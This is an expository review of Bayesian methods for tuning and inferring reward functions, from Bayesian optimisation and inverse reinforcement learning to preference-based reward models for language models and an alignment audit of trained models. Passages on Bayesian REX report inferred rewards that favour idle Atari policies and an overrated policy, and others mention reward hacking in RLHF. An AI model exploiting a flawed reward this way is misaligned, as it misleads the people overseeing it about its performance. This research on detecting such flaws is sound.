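| Weight to try next | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 11.9 | 1.3 |
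| 3 | 56.9 | 15.8 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 4.0 |

Weights of 1 and 6 have the same predicted score, but 6 has three times the expected improvement because its score is more uncertain. The program picks 3, which has a good predicted score and plenty of uncertainty. If training with 3 then gives a score of 66, the expected improvement at 6 falls to 2.4 because the score to beat is higher.

Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* that expected improvement can settle too early on a region that is good but not the best. Another rule ranks candidates by the predicted score plus a multiple of its standard deviation, but someone must choose the multiple.

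### Judging reward weights by a test score

Agarwal and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to tune the auxiliary reward for their table-reading system, which had to distinguish sound programs from ones that were right by accident. The reward had 11 features, including the program's length and how many of the question's names and numbers it used.

1. Choose feature weights by expected improvement.
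2. Rank the successful programs found so far by the auxiliary reward, and keep only the highest-ranked.
3. Train a policy on these for a fixed number of steps, adding any new successful program that ranks higher.
4. Measure the policy's accuracy on held-out questions, and update the surrogate.

This took 512 trials on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, and 384 on the larger WikiSQL. Test accuracy rose from 43.3 to 43.8 per cent on WikiTableQuestions and stayed at 74.2 per cent on WikiSQL. Another method from the same paper did better, with 44.1 and 74.8 per cent. It adjusts the reward weights during a single training run, using the gradient of a validation score.

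Agarwal and colleagues also tested both methods on an agent that had to follow written directions through a maze. The agent earned a reward for reaching the goal by any route, so some of its training examples were routes that didn't follow the directions. The auxiliary reward raised success in new mazes from 69.8 to 72.3 per cent with Bayesian optimisation and to 74.5 per cent with the gradient method. Training only on routes that followed the directions gave 92.6 per cent. Bayesian optimisation needed 2,064 trials here, about 20 times as many as they used to tune the other methods, but it can optimise any measurable score, including ones without a usable gradient.

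Two systems from 2026 use a Gaussian process and expected improvement for robots and vehicles. *Optimal Reward Shaping* tunes the reward function of a self-parking car, scoring it by the average quality of the car's manoeuvres. *PRISM* tunes the weights of a planner that computes the robot's movements as it moves, so candidates don't each need a full training run.

### Tuning rewards that language models write

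In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the components of the reward, such as a bonus for a firm grip, and Bayesian optimisation sets their weights by training policies in simulation. The language model then uses the results to revise the components.

Yang and colleagues compared their method with Eureka, an earlier method in which the language model sets the weights too. On 20 two-handed manipulation tasks, their method needed 58 training runs on average to find its best reward function, and Eureka needed 80. With equal numbers of runs, their policies succeeded 67.5 per cent of the time and Eureka's 46.6 per cent. On six other robot tasks, their method needed 32 runs on average and Eureka needed 99, with success rates of 79.2 and 44.9 per cent. Reward functions written by human researchers led to 45.9 per cent success on the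 two-handed tasks and 43.4 per cent on the other six.

On a third benchmark, Eureka's performance got worse between rounds in 23 per cent of tasks. In three quarters of these cases the language model had changed only the weights, and on one task it kept cycling through the same few settings. When Yang and colleagues replaced their optimiser with the language model but kept the two jobs separate, results were worse on all three benchmarks. The language model was DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the gap may be smaller now.

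Their optimiser also uses the language model's consistency as a prior. The program asks the model for several reward functions and gives each component a higher uncertainty score the less often it recurs. For rare components, the search then stays closer to the best weights found so far. This choice is questionable because Yang and colleagues also found that the rarest components were often new ideas that improved training. They say they compensate by giving more trials to reward functions with high uncertainty, but their pseudocode as printed gives those functions fewer.

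Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, tuned the reward used to train a language model. Normally a reward model, trained on people's preferences, gives one score for a whole answer. They spread this score over the words, using estimates of how much each word contributed, and used Bayesian optimisation to choose how much weight to give each source of estimates. They ran 25 trials of 80 training examples each, with the first five spread evenly over the possible weights. On a dataset of helpful dialogue, the model trained with a single score per answer beat the starting model in 48.7 per cent of comparisons. Combining two sources of word-level estimates raised this to 56.3 per cent, but adding a third lowered it to 51.0. The third source may have been unhelpful, or 25 short trials may have been too few to find a good weight for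 it.

### Judging reward weights by how well they explain behaviour

The score can also measure how well a candidate reward explains demonstrations, as in inverse reinforcement learning. *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations, L(w) = −log P(D | w), so a lower score means a better fit. Each evaluation takes one planning run.

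Their first attempt, with ordinary kernels, gave poor results. The RBF kernel treats rewards as similar when their parameters are close. In one test task, an agent collected coins on a 6-by-6 grid, and one of the three reward parameters added a constant to the reward of every state. Changing this constant doesn't affect behaviour, so two reward functions with very different constants can fit the demonstrations equally well. The kernel treats them as almost unrelated, so the program uses more planning runs to learn the same thing again.

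Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore measure the distance between reward functions after a transformation called the ρ-projection. For each demonstration τ, the program generates some random trajectories τ′ with the same starting state and length, and computes

ρ(w) = exp(R(τ)) / [exp(R(τ)) + Σ exp(R(τ′))],

where R is a trajectory's discounted total reward under w. This compares the demonstration with random behaviour and requires no planning. With 10 demonstrations, each reward function becomes a list of 10 such numbers, and the RBF kernel compares the lists.

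Suppose the demonstration has a total reward of 3 and two random trajectories have 1 and 2. Then ρ = e³/(e³ + e¹ + e²) = 0.67. Adding 5 to all three totals multiplies every term by e⁵ and leaves ρ unchanged. The other changes that don't affect behaviour, such as the cyclist's refunded bridge charge, also leave ρ unchanged. Along a trajectory, these additions cancel except at the two ends. All the trajectories share a starting state, so the first term cancels in the ratio, and discounting makes the last term negligible if the trajectories are long enough.

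Doubling all the rewards changes ρ to 0.87. The optimal policy stays the same, but with β fixed, a Boltzmann-rational person would be more likely to choose the demonstrated trajectory, so the two reward functions predict different behaviour.

The projection can also map rewards with different optimal policies to the same point. If none of the random trajectories or demonstrations reaches a certain state, changing the reward there has no effect on ρ, even if the change would make the optimal policy go straight to that state.

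Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on the coin grid and on a 20,199-state road network from the Swedish town of Borlänge. A trial succeeded if the learned reward function led to as much true reward as the expert earned. Each round below includes a planning run.

| Method | Coin grid: success | Coin grid: rounds | Roads: success | Roads: rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation, ρ-projection | 70% | 16 | 100% | 2 |
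| Bayesian optimisation, RBF kernel | 50% | 30 | 80% | 9.5 |
| Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 method | 80% | 631 | 80% | 98 |

The number of rounds varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 16 for the ρ-projection on the coin grid. In a continuous maze where planning required a reinforcement learning run, the ρ-projection succeeded in 80 per cent of trials and the RBF kernel in 20 per cent. The road test used simulated drivers with known weights. On 54 real trips, where the true reward is unknown, the ρ-projection explained the drivers' routes slightly less well than the ordinary kernels.

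In a task where a robot arm had to reach a target, more search made the policy worse because the reward function with the best likelihood did not express the purpose of the task. The reward function penalized the arm whenever it was further from the target than some threshold. At round 11 the program had found a small threshold, which makes the arm go to the target. By round 90 it had found a large threshold that explained the demonstrations better, but the arm reached the target less often.

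### Two kinds of posterior

The Gaussian process gives a posterior over the performance surface, meaning the score that each w would earn. A posterior over rewards says how probable it is that w is what the person wants. When the score is the negative log-likelihood, they are related by

P(w | D) ∝ P(w) exp(−L(w)).

Suppose planning runs show that rewards A and B both have L = 10. The surrogate then has no uncertainty about L for either reward, but if A and B have equal prior probabilities, they are still equally likely to be the true reward. Another demonstration might distinguish them, but more planning runs cannot.

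Suppose a third reward, C, has not been tried and has a predicted L of 14 with a standard deviation of 3. Its expected improvement is only 0.13, so a search for the best fit is unlikely to try it. If we put the predicted value into the formula, C gets a posterior probability of 0.009. But the formula is exponential in L, so even a small chance that C fits very well can greatly increase its probability. Averaging exp(−L) over the surrogate's uncertainty gives exp(−14 + 3²/2) = exp(−9.5), and the probability of C rises to 0.45. A surrogate can therefore be good enough to find the best-fitting reward while leaving the posterior over rewards almost undetermined.

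Balakrishnan and colleagues compared the two kinds of posterior on the coin grid and the road network. The 2007 method gave high probability to rewards near the true one but missed other regions that explained the behaviour equally well. Their surrogate found several of these. With a uniform prior, a correct posterior would include the missed regions, so the 2007 method's sampler probably had not explored enough.

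When the score is a test result, as in Agarwal and colleagues' trials, the only posterior is over the performance surface. Koo and colleagues prove that their method of spreading the reward over words leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The weights still affect the measured score because they change how quickly and reliably the language model learns. A higher score therefore indicates a better training signal, even among reward functions that share an optimal policy.

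### Planning once and reusing the behaviour

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the likelihood of each candidate reward from a library of behaviour prepared in advance. They draw reward functions evenly from the space of possibilities, plan once for each, and record examples (sⱼ, aⱼ, wⱼ) of the states visited, the actions taken and the reward weights behind them. The likelihood of an observed state and action under any other w is then a weighted average over the library:

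P(s, a | w) ≈ Σ c(w, wⱼ) d(s, a; sⱼ, aⱼ) / Σ c(w, wⱼ).

The function c is close to 1 when two reward functions are similar and close to 0 when they are far apart, and d does the same for states and actions. Suppose there is only one state, and the library contains two reward functions with equally many examples. Agents with w = 0 went left 90 per cent of the time, and agents with w = 1 did so 30 per cent of the time. If similarity falls off as exp(−(distance/0.5)²), the predicted probability of going left for a candidate with w = 0.25 is 0.83. The sampler can test thousands of candidates this way without further planning.

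The formula contains neither Q-values nor β. Its model of how people choose comes from the library, so the method assumes that the demonstrator acts like the agents in it. In a revised version, Mandyam and colleagues expect less accurate likelihoods if the library's behaviour is not optimal for its rewards. The estimate covers how often a state occurs as well as which action follows, so if the demonstrator starts in a different place from the library's agents, the method will count that as evidence about what she wants.

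Mandyam and colleagues prove that, as the library and the number of demonstrations grow without limit, the posterior concentrates on rewards that lead to the same behaviour as the true one. The proof requires that the prior give some probability to rewards close to the true one and that the library's rewards cover the whole reward space. They don't show how much data this takes.

On a 4-by-4 grid, the method found rewards with lower regret than the 2007 sampler for the same number of planning runs. This comparison favours the new method, because the 2007 sampler normally needs several thousand steps, and Mandyam and colleagues acknowledge that it had too few. The new method also had lower regret than AVRIL, a variational method that learns a policy and a distribution over rewards together, though AVRIL needed only one run.

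The clinical test used a simulator of sepsis treatment built from de-identified hospital records. A patient's state has 46 features, such as blood pressure and lactate, and 25 treatment combinations are possible. Mandyam and colleagues defined the reward as a weighted sum of changes in three organ-failure scores, with weights they chose, and trained an agent to act as the expert. The new method's rewards had lower regret than AVRIL's. The researchers left out the 2007 method because it would have taken too much computation.

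They also used a neural network to compress the state and action into three features, and tested five sets of true weights. The new method had lower average regret in four of the five, but most of the differences were small compared with the spread. In the closest case, regret was 5.51 for the new method and 5.64 for AVRIL, with standard deviations of 1.55 and 1.2.

These tests did not use any doctor's decisions to infer a reward. Doing that would require a library of behaviour from several clinicians, a record of who made each decision, and knowledge of the reward function behind each clinician's choices, which is what the method is meant to find.

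### Why more parameters make both harder

A surrogate can predict well only near weights already tried. Dividing each weight's range into five parts gives 25 combinations for two weights and almost 10 million for ten. Zhou and colleagues list poor sample efficiency in high dimensions among the basic limits of Gaussian processes. Balakrishnan and colleagues learned only two or three parameters in each task and left larger problems to future work. Their projection should help when many parameters have little effect on behaviour, because it places rewards that differ only in those parameters close together.

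The library method has a similar problem. If two reward functions each have two parameters drawn at random between 0 and 1, the distance between them averages about 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.25. With 25 parameters, the average is about 2.0 and the standard deviation is still about 0.24, so nearly all the rewards in the library are about equally far from any candidate. A broad similarity function then averages over agents with very different reward functions, and a narrow one leaves almost no examples to average.

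Mandyam and colleagues inferred a separate reward for each cell of a 5-by-5 grid, which meant 25 parameters. The posterior mean still led to the right behaviour, but some of its rewards were clearly wrong. On a 10-by-10 grid, they replaced the 100 separate rewards with two weights, one for each coordinate, and the method recovered the weights' signs and relative sizes. Describing the sepsis reward with three organ-failure scores makes inference practical in the same way, but it assumes that nothing else matters to the clinician.

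## From 2020: comparisons in place of demonstrations, up to language models

Surrogate models and libraries of behaviour reduce the number of planning runs but do not eliminate them. Inferring the reward from a person's choice between two finished behaviours requires no planning runs, because a program can count the features of both behaviours once and reuse the counts for every candidate reward.

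The usual likelihood is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It is the Boltzmann rule with two options:

P(A preferred to B | w) = exp(β w·φ(A)) / [exp(β w·φ(A)) + exp(β w·φ(B))].

The only alternative is the behaviour the person turned down, so the normalising constant has two terms and involves no Q-values.

Suppose the cyclist from the earlier example sees both rides on a map, and β is 0.5.

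- If a minute of traffic costs her 2, the towpath totals −27 and the main road −33, so she prefers the towpath with probability 0.95.
- If it costs her 0.5, the totals are −27 and −25.5, and the probability is 0.32.

Her preference for the towpath therefore favours the first candidate by about 3 to 1.

A single comparison carries little information. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) compared inference from ranked random trajectories with standard Bayesian inference from optimal demonstrations on 100 random 6-by-6 grids. With two trajectories each, the policy learned from rankings lost 1.78 in reward on average, and the policy learned from demonstrations lost 0.04. With ten each, both lost about 0.02. When the standard method received random trajectories instead, it lost about 3 however many there were, because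 it assumed that they were nearly optimal. The rankings came from the true reward, so they had none of the mistakes that people's rankings would contain.

### Bayesian REX

Brown and colleagues designed Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX) for Atari video games, where the input is screen pixels and nobody supplies a list of features.

1. Train a neural network to compress what is on the screen into 64 numbers. It learns by predicting which action came between two screens, what the next features will be, how far apart two screens are in time and which of two clips comes from the better game. It also has to reconstruct the screen from the 64 numbers.
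2. Freeze the network, and add up the 64 features over each demonstration to get its feature counts.
3. Sample the weights w by Markov chain Monte Carlo, using the Bradley-Terry likelihood and rescaling each proposal to length 1.

Computing the total rewards of 12 demonstrations under a new candidate reward function takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. A laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have needed more than 10 hours of training on a graphics processor to draw a single sample.

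Brown and colleagues took demonstrations from partly trained agents and ranked them by game score, which they hid from the learner. They trained one policy on the posterior mean reward and another on the most probable reward. The table compares the policies' average game scores with those of T-REX, an earlier method that fits a single reward function to the same rankings.

| Game | Best demonstration | Posterior mean | Most probable reward | T-REX |
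|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

(Some tables in the paper's appendix swap the two middle columns, but its separate evaluations of the policies agree with the order here.)

Both policies beat the best demonstration in every game. T-REX did too, and it scored higher than both in Enduro and Seaquest, so outperforming the demonstrator does not require the posterior. The posterior's main advantage is that it measures uncertainty. It may understate that uncertainty, because the likelihood treats the 66 pairs from 12 ranked demonstrations as independent judgements.

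### A lower bound on performance

In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum had already used a posterior over rewards to judge policies by value at risk, a measure from finance. For each reward sampled from the posterior, they computed how much return a policy loses compared with the best policy for that reward. They then took the 95th percentile of these losses. The absolute worst case would be a reward that puts all its weight on the feature the policy handles worst, even if the demonstrations make that reward very improbable.

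A small sample may contain too few bad cases, so the method sets the bound at a loss slightly larger than the sample's 95th percentile. With 100 samples, using the 99th smallest loss gives 95 per cent confidence that the bound is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. This calculation assumes independent samples, but successive steps of a Markov chain are not independent.

A robot can use the bound to decide where to ask for help and when to stop asking. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019), the robot computes the value at risk separately for each starting state, requests a demonstration where it is highest, and stops when it is low everywhere. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) compares the bound with the true loss on 5-by-5 grids. The bound held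 in almost every case and came close to zero after five or six demonstrations. The simulated demonstrators always acted optimally, so the test shows that the calculation works when the model of the demonstrator is about right.

All three methods measure loss, so they need the optimal policy for every sampled reward. Bayesian REX avoids this by putting a lower bound on the return instead. Brown and colleagues ran each policy 100 times to estimate its feature counts φ(π), computed w·φ(π) for every sampled w, and took the 5th percentile as the bound. The bound is enough to rank policies, but it doesn't show how far any of them is from optimal.

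The bound was tested on policies that never do anything. In some games, an idle player survives for a very long time without scoring. Better players also tend to last longer, so a reward function that gives a small reward for every step can explain the rankings well while also giving the idle policy a high return. The prior may have made this worse, because it excludes any weights that give the lowest-ranked demonstration a negative total, which favours positive rewards per step. The table compares the idle policy with the most trained of four ordinary policies.

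| Game | Policy | Predicted mean return | Lower bound | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | Idle | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest | Trained | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest | Idle | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

The predicted mean favours idling in all three games. In Beam Rider the bound reveals the problem, because some plausible reward functions give a slightly negative reward per step, which adds up over the 99,994 steps the idle player survives. In Seaquest nearly all the sampled reward functions favour idling, so the bound fails to reveal the problem. Adding one ranked stretch of idle play lowered the bound from 842.5 to −578.2, but someone had to suspect idling before adding it.

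The bound can also be low for a good policy. In Breakout, the policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401 but had a bound of −370. No demonstration had scored more than 32, so under the posterior, hitting the upper bricks could still be bad. Worst-case planning avoids unfamiliar good outcomes for the same reason. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked game by this policy and one by the idle policy, the bounds changed to 289 for this policy and −13.5 for the idle one.

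The result for the first 2,000 steps of Beam Rider was more worrying. A policy trained on the inferred reward had a higher bound than one trained on the real score (38.1 against 19.5) but scored much lower (649 against 2,135). Training on a reward drawn from the posterior favours behaviour whose value the posterior overestimates, so the bound is least reliable for policies trained this way, which are the ones that most need checking.

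Brown and colleagues state that the bounds are safe only if the features are good, the sampler has converged and the preferences are accurate. They also tried an ensemble of five separately trained reward networks. Unlike the posterior, it rated the idle policy below the weakest trained policy on average in all five games. But in Breakout and Seaquest it also rated the better trained policies below the weakest one on average.

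### Reward models for language models

Developers use the same likelihood to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. *RewardUQ* (2026) points out that standard reward models give no measure of how uncertain their scores are.

Researchers usually add an uncertainty estimate to a reward model either by training an ensemble or by inferring a posterior over the last layer, as in Bayesian REX. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) fits a Gaussian around the most probable values of about 512 last-layer weights and uses the uncertainty to choose which comparisons to request. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the score can discourage a language model from exploiting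 the reward model's mistakes. But *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) notes that this helps only if the posterior is well calibrated, and that ordinary training data worsen calibration by recording a 51 per cent preference and a 99 per cent preference as the same label.

### The Alignment Auditor

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use comparisons to infer what a language model has been trained to prefer. They trained copies of models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters to avoid toxic text, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. Each original and its trained copy then continued the same prompts. The researchers counted the trained copy's continuation as the preferred one in each pair, so no person had to judge the pairs.

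The reward of a continuation is w·φ, where φ is an average of the language model's frozen internal representations of the text. Each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero. The likelihood is Bradley-Terry with a fixed β.

The first stage of the audit approximates the posterior by variational inference. It looks for a distribution q, with a separate mean and variance for each weight, that maximises

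E[log P(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior),

where the expectation is over weights drawn from q. The first term is higher when those weights explain the comparisons, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. Because q ignores correlations between weights, it tends to be too narrow.

The inferred reward scored the copy's continuation higher in 75 per cent of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and in 77 per cent for one with 8 billion. When a toxic text was paired with a harmless one, it scored the harmless text higher 83 per cent of the time with the smaller model and 92 per cent with the larger. In a second test, on helpfulness, it scored the preferred answer higher in about 73 per cent of pairs with either model.

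The second stage checks how far to trust the posterior. Bou and colleagues split the comparisons into five batches and used the posterior from each batch as the prior for the next. They measured the posterior's spread by the logarithm of its volume, which was −196 after a single round of inference and −897 after five. Accuracy on pairs barely changed, at 76 and 75 per cent. They conclude that the sequential procedure removes ambiguity about the reward. But exact Bayesian inference gives the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in batches. The extra narrowing therefore came from the approximation or the additional optimisation steps if the single round used all the comparisons, and from more data if it used only one batch.

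Bou and colleagues also inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested whether the variance of the reward could identify the resulting texts. The variance ranked a text from an altered prompt above one from an unaltered prompt 86 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 63 to 71 per cent for the mean reward and less than 60 per cent for the toxicity classifier. The variance is therefore useful for flagging unfamiliar text. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance and a text's distance from the training data, which they take as evidence that the uncertainty is genuine. However, much of that correlation follows from how the variance is calculated. The variance of the reward w·φ is Σ σᵢ²φᵢ², where σᵢ² is the variance of weight i, and the features are scaled to have mean zero on the training data. Texts with unusual features therefore get a high variance whether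 or not the inferred reward is wrong for them.

In the third stage, they trained the original 1-billion-parameter model on the posterior mean reward. With the reward from the first batch, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing broken fragments of text. With the rewards from later batches, its writing stayed fluent and toxicity fell about as much as when it trained on the real classifier. Training used only the mean, so the uncertainty measured in the earlier stages could not prevent the failure with the first batch.

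Bou and colleagues could check the result because they had chosen the true reward themselves. An auditor of a commercial model usually would not know the true reward, and would also need a version of the model from before the training in question.

### Beliefs over process reward models

A process reward model scores a partial solution to a problem by estimating the chance that it will lead to a correct answer. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, attach 20 small networks to one shared language model and treat the estimate r from each as a candidate reward. Their evidence is a measured success rate instead of a comparison. For each partial solution in the training data, a language model wrote 16 continuations, of which K were correct. With the settings they use, the belief in a candidate is proportional to

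[r^K (1 − r)^(16 − K)]^20 × exp(−20r).

The part in square brackets is the binomial likelihood of K successes. Ordinary Bayesian inference would use it once, so raising it to the power of 20 counts every result 20 times. The last factor shifts belief towards lower estimates and does not depend on the evidence. Qiao and colleagues add it because the continuations in the training data often come from a stronger model than the one that later solves the problems, which makes the estimates too high. Replacing the second 20 with a much larger number would turn this into worst-case planning over the 20 estimates.

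Suppose there are only two candidates, with estimates of 0.6 and 0.7, and 11 of the 16 continuations were correct. Ordinary inference gives the higher estimate a probability of 0.56. The power of 20 raises this to 0.994, and the last factor lowers it to 0.96. The resulting weights are deliberately sharpened and tilted, so they are not posterior probabilities.

New problems have no success counts, so another small network learns from separate data to predict the weights the binomial part would give. The program then applies the last factor and averages the 20 estimates.

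Qiao and colleagues tested this on four sets of questions about images, many of them mathematical. The average squared error of the estimates was 0.173, compared with 0.209 for a standard process reward model. They also had a language model write 16 answers to each question and used the scores to choose one. A single answer was right 51.8 per cent of the time on average. Choosing the most common answer raised this to 54.3 per cent, choosing with the standard process reward model to 55.0, and choosing with the new method to 56.5. Leaving out either the binomial weights or the shift towards lower estimates lowered the new method's result by 0.6 to 0.8 points. These gains are small, and results on individual question sets typically varied by 0.5 to 1.1 points between training runs, but the new method also came first on average with a second language model.

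### Frozen features and the return of planning

Fast inference from comparisons depends on fixing the features beforehand. The posterior then represents uncertainty about how much each feature matters, but not about whether important features are missing. If two behaviours have identical feature counts, every sampled w gives them the same reward, so the posterior assigns probability 1 to their being equally good, even if a person would strongly prefer one. Brown and colleagues leave detecting missing features to future work, and Bou and colleagues list weak features among the limits of their audit. The 20 networks in the process reward model also share one set of features.

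Some methods extend the uncertainty beyond the network's last layer. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes Laplace-LoRA, which infers an approximate posterior over small trainable modules added to a language model, so that the features also become uncertain. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats both the representation of each answer and the last layer's weights as random. However, the randomness in the representation stands for ambiguity in people's preferences, not doubt about whether the network has learned the right features.

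Producing a policy also requires planning again. After five minutes of sampling, Brown and colleagues trained each Atari policy on 50 million frames, and Bou and colleagues needed a new training run for every posterior they tested. This is still far fewer runs than one per candidate reward. But training can lead the policy to behaviour unlike anything in the comparisons, where the inferred reward has the least evidence. Correcting the reward then takes new comparisons that include this behaviour, followed by another training run. Using the reward to choose among 16 answers from a language model avoids the training, but the result can't be better than the best of those answers.

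## From 2021: inferring values first and rewards second

The likelihood of demonstrations, unlike that of comparisons between finished behaviours, depends on Q-values, and finding the Q-values for a candidate reward normally takes a planning run. Three methods published between 2021 and 2026 avoid this run by proposing Q-values first and then calculating the rewards they imply.

### One subtraction instead of a planning run

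Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)].

If an action has a Q-value of 10, the best action in the next state has a Q-value of 8 and γ is 0.9, then the action's reward is 10 − 7.2 = 2.8. When all the Q-values are given, you can find each reward with one such subtraction. Finding Q-values from rewards is harder because each Q-value depends on others that are also unknown.

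Each reward function has exactly one set of optimal Q-values, and vice versa, so a posterior over Q-values is also a posterior over rewards. The likelihood uses the Q-values directly, and the prior uses the rewards they imply.

Demonstrations still leave the Q-values partly undetermined, because they only reveal differences in Q-value between actions in the same state. Q-values of 10 and 9 for actions A and B explain an expert's choices as well as 5 and 4 do. If both actions lead to a state whose best Q-value is 8, the first pair implies rewards of 2.8 and 1.8, and the second implies −2.2 and −3.2. Only the prior and evidence from other states can favour one pair over the other.

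Two methods that don't compute a posterior use the same inversion. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) works backwards from the final states to find a reward function that reproduces a Boltzmann-rational expert's action probabilities. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) trains a single network to predict Q-values, replacing the maximum with a smooth version, log Σ exp Q(s′, a′), and obtains both a policy and a reward function from it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that fitting the demonstrations this way does not identify a unique reward, so the choice of reward depends on an extra term that penalises some more than others.

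### AVRIL: a distribution over rewards, but one set of Q-values

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to learn from hospital records, where nobody can try out treatments on patients to see what happens. Their method, AVRIL, trains two neural networks together. One gives a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, which define a distribution q. The other gives a single estimate of each Q-value. Training maximises

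Σ log P(a | s; Q) − KL(q ‖ prior) + λ Σ log q(Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′)),

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action in the records.

The first term is higher when the Q-values predict the expert's actions. The second keeps the reward distribution close to the prior. The third, weighted by λ, links the networks by making the reward implied by the Q-values probable under q. Training happens once and involves no planning.

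Chan and van der Schaar acknowledge that this is "theoretically suspect", because a set of Q-values belongs to one reward function and cannot represent a distribution. In a correct posterior, uncertainty about the Q-values carries over to the rewards, but AVRIL's subtraction gives one number for each recorded step. The third term grows as q concentrates around that number.

A short calculation shows the effect. Take one recorded step, a normal prior with variance 1, and a distribution q centred on the implied reward. The parts of the objective that depend on the variance v are

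−½(v − log v) − ½λ log v,

which is highest at v = 1 − λ. The width of the posterior is therefore set by λ, whatever the demonstrations reveal. At λ = 0 it is as wide as the prior, and as λ approaches 1 it shrinks to a point.

Bajgar and colleagues found this sensitivity in 2026 on a 3-by-3 grid, using a version of AVRIL that uses the environment's known dynamics. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation of the reward fell below 0.2 in five of the nine states, when it should have been between 40 and 64. Raising λ to 0.5 made it almost zero in eight states, and lowering λ to 0.1 made the posterior essentially the same as the prior. The five actions in each state shared one reward. If the prior term counts once per state and the tie counts once per action, the calculation above gives a variance of zero at λ = 0.2.

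Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on real intensive-care clinicians' decisions about whether to put a patient on a ventilator and whether to give antibiotics. It predicted held-out decisions more accurately than five other methods, although several of those were already right 87 to 88 per cent of the time on the ventilator decision. The inferred reward for ventilating a patient rose as blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense. Nobody knows the clinicians' true reward function, so these results cannot show whether the posterior has the right width.

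*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) adapts AVRIL's objective to training language models.

### ValueWalk: sampling the Q-values

Bajgar and colleagues introduced ValueWalk in 2024 to sample from the full posterior. For an environment with finitely many states and known dynamics, it works as follows.

1. Propose a Q-value for every state and action.
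2. Find the best action in each state. Use these actions and the known dynamics to build a matrix M, which gives the probability that each state-action pair leads to each other pair.
3. Compute all the rewards at once as R = (I − γM)Q, where I is the identity matrix.
4. Compute the prior density of the Q-values as P(R) × det(I − γM).
5. Compute the Boltzmann likelihood of the demonstrations from the Q-values.
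6. Multiply the prior density by the likelihood, and use the result to accept or reject the Q-values together with their rewards.

The determinant in line 4 corrects for the change from rewards to Q-values. Suppose an agent can stay in a state forever or leave and end the episode, and γ is 0.9. If staying is best, its Q-value is ten times its reward. Rewards spanning a range of 1 therefore give Q-values spanning a range of 10, so the same prior probability is spread over a range ten times as wide. The determinant is 0.1 in this case and 1 if leaving is best. Without it, the sampler would give ten times too much weight to candidates for which staying is best.

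The determinant changes only when the best action changes in some state, so a program can store it between steps. Bajgar and colleagues report that leaving it out made no significant difference to their samples. They also prove that a valid sampler for the Q-values produces valid samples of the rewards. In practice they use a smooth version of the maximum, which makes this determinant only an approximation.

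The smooth version lets the program calculate the gradient of the posterior, which is how it changes as each Q-value changes. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses this gradient to propose distant points that are still probable, whereas the 2007 sampler, PolicyWalk, takes small random steps. To separate the two improvements, Bajgar and colleagues also built a version of PolicyWalk that uses gradients but still plans for each candidate reward. The table gives the seconds each method needed per effective sample, equivalent to one independent draw.

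| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, using gradients made sampling about 13 times faster, and sampling Q-values instead of rewards made it another 24 times faster. On the smallest grid, statistical tests found no significant difference between the rewards sampled by PolicyWalk and ValueWalk, so the extra speed did not come from sampling a different distribution.

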